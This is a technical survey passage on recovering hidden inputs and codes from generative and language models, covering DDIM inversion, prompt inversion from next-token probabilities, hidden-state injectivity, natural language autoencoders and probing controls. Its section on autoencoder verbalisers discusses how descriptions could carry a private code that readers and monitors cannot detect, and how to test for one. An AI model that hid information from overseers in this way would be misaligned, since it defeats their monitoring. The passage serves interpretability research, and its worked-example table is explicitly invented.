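Because standard DDIM is deterministic, researchers can also run it approximately in reverse, from a picture back to its starting noise. This is DDIM inversion. It uses the diffusion model's own denoising network and needs no second one. At each step of generation, the sampler uses the network's noise prediction ε(xₜ) to turn a noisy image xₜ into a slightly cleaner one, xₜ₋₁. Solving the same equation for the noisier image gives

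xₜ = a xₜ₋₁ + b ε(xₜ)

where a and b are known numbers that depend on the step. The difficulty is that xₜ, the unknown, appears on both sides. DDIM inversion gets round this by using ε(xₜ₋₁), the network's prediction for the image it already has. The error is small when neighbouring steps are nearly alike and grows when the sampler takes few, large steps. For a text-to-image model, the prediction also depends on the prompt, so whoever inverts the picture needs that too.

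Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, generated images from known noise, inverted them, and compared the recovered noise with the original. In true noise, neighbouring pixels are uncorrelated. To test for this, they averaged the 20 strongest correlations between values within 8×8-pixel patches, which gives about 0.04 for true noise by chance. They also measured the standard deviation of the recovered values, which should be 1, separately for smooth parts of the picture, such as sky or a plain wall, and for the rest.

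| Model | Correlation in recovered noise | Spread in smooth areas | Spread elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.382 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| ADM, 64 × 64 pixels | 0.126 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| ADM, 256 × 256 pixels | 0.161 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 0.498 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| LDM (faces) | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| DiT | 0.103 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| SDXL | 0.155 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

In all seven models, the recovered noise values were too close to zero, especially in smooth areas of the image, where the error against the true noise was also larger. Some of the recovered arrays show the rough shape of the object in the picture, so the recovered noise is partly a faint copy of the image.

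Staniszewski and colleagues measured the error of each inversion step separately on 4,000 images, starting each step from the exact intermediate image saved during generation. For smooth areas, most of the error came from the first tenth of the inversion steps, when the picture is still almost clean. The network's predictions for these areas varied much less during inversion than during generation.

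The model can often regenerate the picture well despite these errors. As with GANs, a code can produce nearly the right image without being the right code. The errors matter more for editing, and blends between two recovered noise arrays were worse than blends between true ones. The researchers replaced the first inversion steps with random noise added to the picture, which removed most of the correlations and improved the edits without harming reconstruction. But this new noise is not the noise that produced the picture, so the recovered array looks more like a typical code without necessarily being closer to the true one.

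### Prompts from next-token probabilities

A language model receives a text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In recovering its input, the prompt takes the place of the latent code. The training labels still require no annotation, because whoever runs the model knows the prompt. But prompts don't follow a simple random distribution. A recovery network can learn what prompts are usually like and guess much of the text from that. And because the entropy of the prompts is unknown, the network's loss no longer gives a definite lower bound on how many bits of information the output carries about the prompt.

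In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained such a network on 2.33 million instructions. It took all 32,000 of the frozen model's next-token probabilities, split into 42 segments, and produced a prompt of up to 64 tokens. For Llama-2 7B, it reproduced 27 per cent of new prompts exactly. Its token-level F1 score, which combines the share of its tokens that were correct with the share of the true tokens it found, was 78 out of 100.

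The network did worse on other kinds of prompts, exactly reproducing 10.5 per cent of a set of programming prompts and 6.3 per cent of a set from conversations with an assistant. Part of its original score therefore probably came from having been trained on similar prompts.

Morris and colleagues also trained a version that received the model's written response instead of its probabilities. For the chat version of Llama-2, this network recovered no prompts exactly, while the one that received probabilities recovered 23 per cent. Its F1 score was closer, at 65 against 76. A response such as "Bogotá" fits many differently worded questions about the capital of Colombia. The probabilities of the tokens that the model did not choose help to distinguish those questions.

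A smaller experiment shows how little this extra information can matter to the model's prediction. The researchers took 100 Wikipedia texts, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the next-token probabilities before and after. They first measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends mainly on the likely tokens and can fall to almost nothing when the changed word is far from the end. They also counted how many binary digits of the probabilities differed, and here a clear difference remained. The choice of synonym still affected the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, where it would hardly ever change what the model writes.

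Later methods use more of the output. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) gives the recovery network the probabilities from several steps of a response. This would normally be far too much data, but the probabilities depend on a much shorter list of internal numbers, so a linear calculation can compress them without loss. *PTP* (2026) works from responses alone. It trains a network to write text backwards, predicting each token from those that follow it, and then fine-tunes it on pairs of prompts and responses. Its formal definition of success accepts any prompt that leads to the given response, not only the one the user wrote.

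### Different prompts, different hidden states

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token of the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. Their theorem covers the usual kind of transformer, in which each token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones.

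The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last hidden states as a function of the model's weights. If every component of the model is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so is this function. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which weights drawn from a normal distribution avoid with probability 1. A single choice of weights that gives the prompts different last hidden states rules out the first case. For example, the weights can copy information to the last token from the first position where the prompts differ. There are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, so with probability 1 no two of them share a last hidden state.

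Nikolaou and colleagues show that a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the distribution of possible weights but cannot flatten it onto the thin set. The conclusion therefore holds after any fixed number of training steps.

They also looked for collisions in existing models. Among 100,000 prompts, which form about five billion pairs, they found none in any of the models they tested. The closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. In a harsher test on two smaller models, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. They again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

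Finally, they used the result to recover prompts exactly. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying tokens until one reproduces the observed hidden state at that position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Like inversion by optimisation, it uses the model's own weights instead of a trained recovery network. It also needs the hidden states at every position. The last state alone determines the prompt, according to the theorem, but they leave an efficient method for recovering it from that state to future work.

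The theorem requires analytic activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It covers plain and mini-batch gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with variants such as Adam. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that one can also create a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same internal representation.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns real numbers with unlimited precision. On a real computer, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a last state, and the claim that every prompt has its own is false for long inputs. Nearly all of those prompts would be gibberish, though, and the tests on ordinary text suggest that people won't come across a collision.

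The word "invertible" in the title applies only when the model's inputs are actual sequences of tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that several components of a transformer give the same result for different inputs if those inputs can be any lists of numbers.

### Why recoverability does not show use

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find something about the prompt in the hidden states, the information is still there. This follows from their theorem, within the limits of precision. They also say that the theorem gives probing a sound foundation, but it makes a successful probe less informative, because a hidden state that determines the whole prompt also determines every property of the prompt, including those that make no difference to the model.

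If a user types two spaces after a comma instead of one, the hidden states change slightly, and the algorithm can recover the extra space even if the model writes exactly the same answer. This is also true of an untrained model, since the theorem holds for random weights. Exact recovery therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned to use some part of its prompt, or whether it has learned anything at all. Researchers can test whether the model uses that part with an intervention, by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

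How easily a limited network can recover a property varies between models and layers. This usable information can tell us something about how a model organizes its input, because if a small linear probe can find a property in one layer, that property is at least readily available to the next layer.

### Rebuilding activations from a description

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) use two networks, both adapted from the language model under study. The verbaliser receives one of the model's activation vectors and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor is trained to estimate the vector from those paragraphs alone. The researchers hope that the paragraphs will show what the model represents at that point, including things it doesn't say.

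The arrangement resembles InfoGAN, with the activation in place of the code and the description in place of the image. Both networks train on the same loss, the squared distance between the true and rebuilt activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser outputs separate words, so the researchers train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it more when the reconstructor comes closer to the true activation. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the true ones.

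As in InfoGAN, this loss does not require the output to make sense to people. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers prevented this in two ways. Before the joint training, they trained both networks on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. During the joint training, they penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from how it wrote at the start.

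The descriptions contained real information. In one test, the model was about to complete a rhyming couplet, and the description mentioned a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the line with a rhyme that fitted the edit. In another test, the model had worked out that even numbers earned a reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, the model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector.

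Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that such edits show that the state affects the model's choice, but doubt that they show what the state is. The added vector contains the content of the edit, so the model might respond to it as it would to a sentence in the prompt. The state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the edit would have the same effect in each case.

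### Tests for a private code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the verbaliser's descriptions contained a code that the reconstructor could use but readers couldn't see. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French, then gave the altered text to the reconstructor. If information was hidden in the choice or order of words, reconstruction should have become much worse. It became only slightly worse, and the gap did not grow during training. Summarising the descriptions in two or three sentences worsened reconstruction more, but a summary also removes ordinary information.

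These tests are good evidence against a code in the wording, but they would miss a code in the content. If the verbaliser always described legal texts as recipes and the reconstructor had learned to reverse this, the descriptions would be false, but paraphrasing or translating them would not stop the reconstructor from working.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, came close to building such a system. Using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, they first trained the two networks on deliberately false summaries written by Claude. After joint training, this pair explained 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for a pair that started from honest summaries. But only 0.7 per cent of its claims about the text were plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the other pair, down from 21 per cent before joint training.

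The false descriptions may have worked without an elaborate code. Even when told to invent things, Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly. In a side experiment, Zhang and Turner kept only the final paragraph of each honest summary, which described the last word, and still reached 67 per cent. A few true details may therefore account for most of the reconstruction. The false claims could instead be false in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to use, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

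Larger models make plausible claims more often. Zhang and Turner cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in which 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24 per cent of claims about its details were. That system explained 61 per cent of the variance, less than either of Zhang and Turner's systems, although a far larger share of its claims was plausible.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that reconstruction can't detect whether descriptions mean what they appear to say. For any pair of networks, one that describes activations and one that reconstructs them, we can replace every description with another according to a fixed one-to-one rule and have the reconstructor undo the rule before it starts. As with a rotated latent code, every activation is reconstructed exactly as before, but anyone who reads the new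 descriptions literally now reads different claims.

Denamganaï also tested for a private code by changing which reconstructor read the descriptions. If two networks share a convention that other networks lack, a reconstructor from a different pair should get less from the descriptions. For each of 96 conversations, the study used a short true account of what was said and false versions that changed one or two claims. Each reconstructor turned the description and every account into vectors and ranked the accounts by their closeness to the description. Denamganaï measured how many of the false accounts ranked below the true one. For the baseline, the reconstructor got the description of a different conversation. The score is the improvement over this baseline as a share of the largest possible improvement.

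On the Qwen model's descriptions, the reconstructor trained with Qwen scored 17.8 per cent and one trained with Gemma scored 18.1 per cent, so there was no sign of a private code. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than the outside one by 12.2 percentage points. But when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, the outside reconstructor did better by 18 points, and the study has no explanation for this. Swapping reconstructors also can't detect a convention that both pairs share, which is possible because both were trained with the same recipe.

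### Identifying an activation and describing it

Private codes can't be the main reason that the descriptions mislead, because Denamganaï found that the descriptions gave any reader little help in telling true accounts from false ones. A separate language model read each description and chose among the accounts. When the alternatives were about other conversations, it scored 86 per cent on a ranking measure where guessing gives 50. When the alternatives were altered versions of the true account, it achieved only 12 per cent of the possible improvement for Qwen and about 26 per cent for Gemma. When given the conversation itself, it scored almost 100 per cent.

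Šekrst and Geld had argued on philosophical grounds that this could happen. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs text that distinguishes it from other activations. A description with the right topic and last word can do that even if its other claims are wrong. The loss compares each rebuilt vector with a single target, so it doesn't require the verbaliser to rule out a false account that resembles the true one.

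The gap also appears for facts about the model's own processing, which a reader can't check against the conversation. Denamganaï gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one answer, and ran the same questions without the hint to find out when the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the verbaliser's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

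Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and found that neither longer training nor better input improved the result. They suggest activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this as a general explanation, though the two studies used different models and different hints.

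Bazzani and Mossing also report more favourable results in the same paper. They prompted Qwen3-8B to predict a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it received descriptions of its activations than when it received the text itself. The descriptions brought out information that was present in the activations but missing from the model's direct answers.

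They also followed these abilities through 500 rounds of joint training. Every score improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at showing a book's period and at naming a plausible method when the model had solved a mathematics problem without writing out its steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for rebuilding the vector replace such facts. In the extreme case, the verbaliser could repeat the text that produced the activation, which would make reconstruction easy but give the reader nothing new.

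## Control experiments for a recovery network

A recovery network can score highly even if the generator learned nothing from its training data or the code controls nothing visible. A control experiment repeats the measurement under conditions where a high score could only have a less interesting explanation. Most existing controls come from research on probing classifiers, and some mean something different when the labels are random codes.

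### An untrained generator

A generator might pass its code through to the image because of its architecture alone. To test this, the researcher builds a second generator with the same architecture but untrained, random weights, and trains a new recovery network on its output with the same settings.

The untrained generator may well score high. Lei and colleagues proved that a generator with random weights is easy to invert if its layers are wide enough, and Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann found something similar in practice in *Generator Reversal* (2017). They searched generators with completely random weights for codes that matched real images from three datasets, using gradient descent rather than a recovery network. The outline of the picture was recognisable after five steps, and the error quickly became small. Their later paper, *Flexible Prior Distributions for Deep Generative Models*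 (2017), calls this evidence anecdotal.

Training the generator made a difference to the codes themselves. They searched for the codes of 1,024 handwritten digits, once with an untrained GAN and once with a trained one, without using digit labels. They plotted the codes in two dimensions with t-SNE and coloured each point by its digit. With the trained generator, the digits formed separate clusters. The ratio of the distance between clusters to the distance within them was 1.9, compared with 0.1 for the untrained generator. t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, but they used it for both generators.

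The architecture, the search and the digits were the same, so the clusters must come from training. Good reconstructions alone could not have shown this. However, the codes found for real digits are only best matches, and clusters of whole codes don't imply that any single variable controls the digit.

If a recovery network scores as well on the untrained generator as on the trained one, its score is not evidence of learning, though the generator may still have learned something. Training can even lower the score, because an ordinary GAN may come to ignore a code that its random starting weights carried into the image. It is therefore better to compare the two generators on something that training ought to change, such as whether images of the same digit get similar codes.

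Probing research has the same problem. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers. A linear probe on the first layer identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy. When the recurrent layers were replaced with untrained ones, accuracy was still 96.3 per cent. The untrained version kept ELMo's trained representations of single words, which evidently contained most of the information the probe needed.

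### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang were mainly concerned that a powerful probe might learn a task itself, relying little on the model under study. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe succeeds only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

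| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the meaningless one. Hewitt and Liang also cut the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then to 400. For parts of speech, this raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary tags. Cutting the data worked less well for predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, where accuracy on the real task also fell a lot. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

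Selectivity depends on the model as well as the probe, because random tags are easier to learn from a representation that makes words easy to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the control task on a model with random weights and found that accuracy dropped substantially. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property.

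### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of model activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and a first block of t₁ examples, the total is

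L = t₁ log₂ K + the sum of −log₂ p(correct label) over all later examples

where p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short total. Voita and Titov also tried a version in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels, so that a complicated probe costs more bits.

A probe on ELMo's word representations, below the recurrent layers, was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7). But the description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 302,000 for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order eight times and description length never did. Description length also separated trained from untrained models more clearly. In a second set of experiments, accuracy on parts of speech was 97.8 per cent for the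 trained first layer and 95.7 for a random one, while the description lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits.

The same calculation applies to codes. The ten-valued codes of 10,000 images need 33,219 bits without compression. Suppose the recovery network's loss falls to 0.2 bits per image after 100 examples for one generator, but stays at chance until 5,000 examples for another before falling to 0.2. The final losses give identical bounds on mutual information, but the losses summed over all 10,000 images are about 2,300 and 17,600 bits. The few-example training in the variation predictability metric relies on the same idea.

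### The case for a stronger network

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the preference for weak probes. If probing means estimating mutual information, the probe with the lowest loss is best because it gives the tightest bound. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe learned the task. They also object that control tasks penalise memorisation, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

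If a language model gives every sentence different activations, these contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language rather than the model. They accept this awkward consequence of their argument and suggest instead studying how easily the information can be extracted, which is close to what Voita and Titov measure.

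Instead of using random labels, Pimentel and colleagues compare the full representation with a deliberately less informative one. They call the difference in information the gain. For English parts of speech, a probe on the language model BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. A probe that received only a fixed vector for each word, without its context, left 0.39, so the gain was 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages they tested, the estimated gain was zero or negative. The true gain can't be negative, so at least some of these probes had failed to extract information that the full representation contained.

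### What carries over to random codes

Memorisation is the main worry in a control task because the same words appear in training and testing. When the codes are fresh and random, memorising the training images doesn't help with new ones. If the researcher shuffles the codes among the training images, a network of any size will score at chance on new images, so shuffling doesn't test capacity here, but it is still worth doing to check for mistakes. With 10,000 test images and ten equally likely codes, accuracy should be within about 0.6 percentage points of 10 per cent. A clearly higher score means that information has leaked, for example because the test set contains copies of training images.

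When codes repeat, control tasks again serve their original purpose of measuring how well a network can memorise labels. A classifier that can identify 1,024 seeds could also learn a random label for each one and score almost perfectly on new images from those seeds. So if a network predicts that a seed tends to give greyscale pictures, it may only have recognised the seed. Testing on seeds absent from training rules this out.

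Codes can also be linked to something else in the output, such as the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict success from hidden states, but success rates also differ by position, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a ranking score where guessing gives 0.5. If an image generator's users prefer certain seeds for certain prompts, the equivalent control shuffles seeds among images with the same prompt.

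Pimentel and colleagues are right to prefer the strongest network for testing whether the code is present. Capacity matters for the further claim that the code is organised simply, because a strong network can also learn a convoluted rule, though it may need a million examples to do so. Description length helps to assess that claim, but a rule that is simple for a network may not be visible to people.

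The gain may be the most useful of these ideas for code recovery. A human description of an image, such as which digit it shows, can serve as the impoverished version. If the description alone predicts the code nearly as well as the full image does, the code mostly controls what people described.

### A fresh network

Training the recovery network jointly with the generator can distort the generator. *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016) introduced AC-GAN, in which the discriminator also predicts the class label given to the generator. According to the survey *GANs Conditioning Methods* (2024), AC-GAN's images lack variety because the generator tends towards images that are easy to classify. *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (2021) proves that the loss pushes the generator this way even if it already matches the real data. The loss includes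 the uncertainty about the class given the image, so the generator can lower the loss by no longer producing ambiguous images, such as a 4 that could pass for a 9. InfoGAN's loss contains the same kind of term for its code.

To find out whether a score depends on joint training, the researcher freezes the generator, makes new images, and trains a network with a different architecture to predict their codes. If the new network does about as well as the Q-network, a network doesn't need to be trained with the generator to recover the information. If it does much worse, the Q-network may rely on an unusual signal, but the new network may also be weaker or need more data.

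The new network can succeed even if the code is hidden, because it trains on images paired with the right codes and can learn a private convention from them. Two stricter tests withhold those examples. The first gives the images to a Q-network from a separate training run, after matching its code values to the original generator's. Yu and colleagues did nearly this with their fingerprints, and the outside decoder performed close to chance. The second gives real recordings or photographs to the recovery network, as Beguš and Zhou did with real words. Failing either test is less informative than passing, since two generators can have visible codes that divide the images differently.

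### Degraded outputs

Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the output shows how much a recovery network depends on fine detail. The researcher degrades the test images in small steps and plots the network's accuracy at each one, alongside that of an independent classifier of visible content, such as a digit classifier trained on real images. If code recovery falls sharply while digit recognition barely changes, the network was using detail finer than the digit's shape. Tests on CycleGAN's maps followed this pattern, with faint noise ruining the reconstructed photographs.

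A sharp drop in accuracy on degraded images still doesn't prove that there is a hidden code. Networks often fail on images unlike those they trained on, even when the relevant feature is plainly visible. Retraining the recovery network on degraded images helps distinguish this kind of failure from a loss of information. If accuracy returns, the information had survived and the original network couldn't handle the degradation. If it doesn't, the degradation probably destroyed the information, or at least made it too hard for that network to recover. Even then, the lost detail may be a legitimate part of the output, such as the texture of fur or the fine timing of clicks in a recording.

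A gentle decline does not prove that the code is visible either. A plain grey image of 28 by 28 pixels can hide one bit by making each of its 784 pixels one brightness level lighter or darker, in a fixed pattern for 0 and the reverse pattern for 1. If noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels is then added, a detector that knows the pattern can add up all the pixels with the appropriate signs. The signal contributes 784 to the sum and the noise has a standard deviation of √784 × 10, or 280, so the signal is 2.8 standard deviations from zero and the detector is right 99.7 per cent of the time. By contrast, noise with a standard deviation of one level practically erases a code stored in the lowest bits of four pixels. Degrading the image therefore detects fragile signals, but a faint signal can be robust if it covers the whole image.

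### Whether the model uses what a network recovers

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues test whether BERT uses the properties that probes detect in it. They remove one property at a time by training a linear classifier to predict it from the activations, deleting the directions the classifier relies on, and repeating until no linear classifier beats always guessing the most common label. They then measure how much worse BERT predicts words from what remains. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

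| Property removed from BERT's last layer | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase much more accurately than guessing, which is right 59 per cent of the time, but removing this information from BERT did no harm. BERT may have already used it in an earlier layer. Removing grammatical relations seems catastrophic, but it meant deleting 738 directions, and deleting 738 random directions as a control did almost as much damage. The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is much stronger.

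Such removals are often incomplete. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, examined the common shortcut of deleting only the direction a probe found. A new probe trained on the altered activations matched the original probe's accuracy in every case checked. Jiang explains this with the example of a model that stores the same value twice. Deleting one copy disables the old probe, but a new probe can use the other copy, and the model's performance depends on which copy its later layers use. When Jiang deleted directions until no linear probe succeeded, two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy, compared with under 3 per cent for random deletions of the same size.

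It may be better to replace a property than to remove it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) altered BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and checked the result with separately trained probes. On a scale where 1 means the change fully succeeded, two removal methods scored 0.33 and 0.30 at their best overall settings, while a method that switched singular to plural scored 1.00. However, the switch disturbed an unrelated property somewhat more than the removal methods did. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so removal creates activations unlike any the model normally computes.

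Information can also be present where nothing later depends on it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count shapes. In the final layers, a probe could get the total with over 90 per cent accuracy from the activations for the parts of the image that contained objects. But replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count didn't change the answer, because the model takes its answer from a separate summary position. In the middle layers, the probe could get little information about the total from the activations for the same parts, yet replacing them changed the answer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that was perfect at all 32 of a model's layers, although interventions worked in only one region.

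Recovering a randomly drawn code from finished images doesn't show whether the code affected anything that matters. This is much easier to test than in BERT, because the code is an input that the experimenter can change directly, without having to find it among the activations. Canby and colleagues' result suggests switching c from one of its ten values to another, since setting all ten inputs to zero would give the generator a code it never received in training. Removal methods are still needed to study the generator's inner layers, or to find out whether a later system, such as CycleGAN's second generator, depends on a signal in the image.

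### A worked design for a ten-valued code

Suppose a researcher has three jointly trained generators of handwritten digits, A, B and C, and an untrained generator of the same design. Each has a ten-valued code c and noise z. The numbers below are invented accuracies, in per cent, on 10,000 test images. Guessing gives about 10 per cent, except in the last row, where it gives 50.

| Invented result | Untrained | A | B | C |
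|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-network, new images | none | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Fresh network, 50,000 training images | 99 | 97 | 95 | 96 |
| Fresh network, shuffled codes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fresh network, 200 training images | 35 | 91 | 11 | 84 |
| Code predicted from the digit label alone | 11 | 93 | 11 | 13 |
| Fresh network, faint noise added to test images | 97 | 96 | 14 | 94 |
| Fresh network retrained on noisy images | 98 | 97 | 16 | 95 |
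| Real digits: assigned code matches the digit | 14 | 92 | 15 | 16 |
| People notice a change of code | 88 | 98 | 51 | 96 |

For the digit row, a classifier trained on real digits labels each image, and the researcher predicts the code that most often goes with that label. For the real digits, the researcher first uses separate examples to match each code value to a digit, and the fresh network then assigns codes to photographs of handwriting. In the last row, people see two pairs of images and pick the pair whose images differ. The images in one pair have the same z and different values of c, and those in the other pair are identical.

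The Q-networks can't distinguish between A, B and C. The untrained generator's score of 99 per cent also means that the high scores in the first two rows aren't evidence of learning.

In A, the code mostly controls the digit. The digit label alone predicts the code, the recovery network needs few examples, and the match between code and digit also holds for real handwriting. The untrained generator has no such match, so training produced it. If errors are spread evenly over the other nine values, the digit label provides 2.73 bits of information about the code and the whole image provides at least 3.03. The remaining 0.3 bits must come from something else, perhaps stroke style or an additional faint signal.

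B's results suggest a hidden code. People can't see the change, faint noise destroys the signal even for a retrained network, and 200 examples aren't enough to learn it. The fresh network's 95 per cent shows only that another network can learn the convention. To locate the signal, the researcher could subtract one image from another with the same z but a different code, and amplify the difference.

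C's code is visible, robust and easy to learn, but almost unrelated to the digit. The researcher should look at rows of images in which only c changes, guess what it controls (slant, for example), measure the slant of each image, and repeat the test in the digit row using slant instead of the digit. If slant predicts the code 90 per cent of the time, the guess is good.

Other results would need more work before any conclusion. A score of 30 on shuffled codes would mean the test set had leaked, and every other row would be suspect. If noise cut the fresh network's accuracy to 40 and retraining brought it back to 96, the network would have been brittle, and the noise test would give no reason to suspect a hidden code. If the fresh network reached only 60 while the Q-network reached 97, the researcher should first try more data and a larger network.

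Each column describes one trained generator. Ojha and colleagues found that runs of the same method can differ in what the code controls, so a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about the method, not just about A, has to train several generators from different random starting weights and fill in the table for each.
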